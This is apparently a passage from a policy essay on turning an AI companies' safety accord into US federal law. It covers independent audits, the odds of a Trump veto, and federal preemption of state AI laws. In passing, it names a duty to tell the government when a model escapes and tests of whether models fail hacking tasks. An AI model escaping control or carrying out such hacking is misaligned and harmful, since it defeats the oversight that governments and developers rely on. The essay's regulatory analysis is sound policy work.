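This is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute. A law from early 2025 that listed the hacking tasks a model must fail would be useless by now. The argument is much less convincing against the accord's duties, because a requirement to have an independent auditor, or to tell the government when a model escapes, doesn't go out of date when models improve. Congress could put those duties in the statute and let an agency revise the tests, much as it lets an oversight board write the detailed standards for auditors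 of company accounts. The Atlantic Council wants the accord backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight, and such a law could provide both.

Any bill's chance of becoming law depends heavily on Trump. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), the Cato Institute's Juan Londoño expects members of the new Congress to want strict regulation, but their bills will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance for modest legislation that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Cato generally favours that outcome anyway, but his reasoning about the veto is sound. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defence bill. AI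 rules attached to a bill of that kind would have a better chance than a separate AI safety act.

Trump would find it awkward to veto a bill that stuck closely to the accord, because he signed the accord. The companies would find it awkward to oppose such a bill, because they wrote that they were committed to the four steps whether or not anyone required them. The officials who favour some oversight, including Wiles and Bessent, might support it. Trump could more easily justify vetoing a stricter bill that required an agency to approve each release.

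In return for the president's signature, however, the administration would probably want the federal law to override state AI laws, which it has spent a year trying to get rid of. The companies would like that too, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. If Congress wrote the four layers into law with small penalties and cancelled California's and New York's laws, the signatories would have a legal duty to hire an auditor, but neither state could use those laws to penalise them for misleading the public about what the auditor found.
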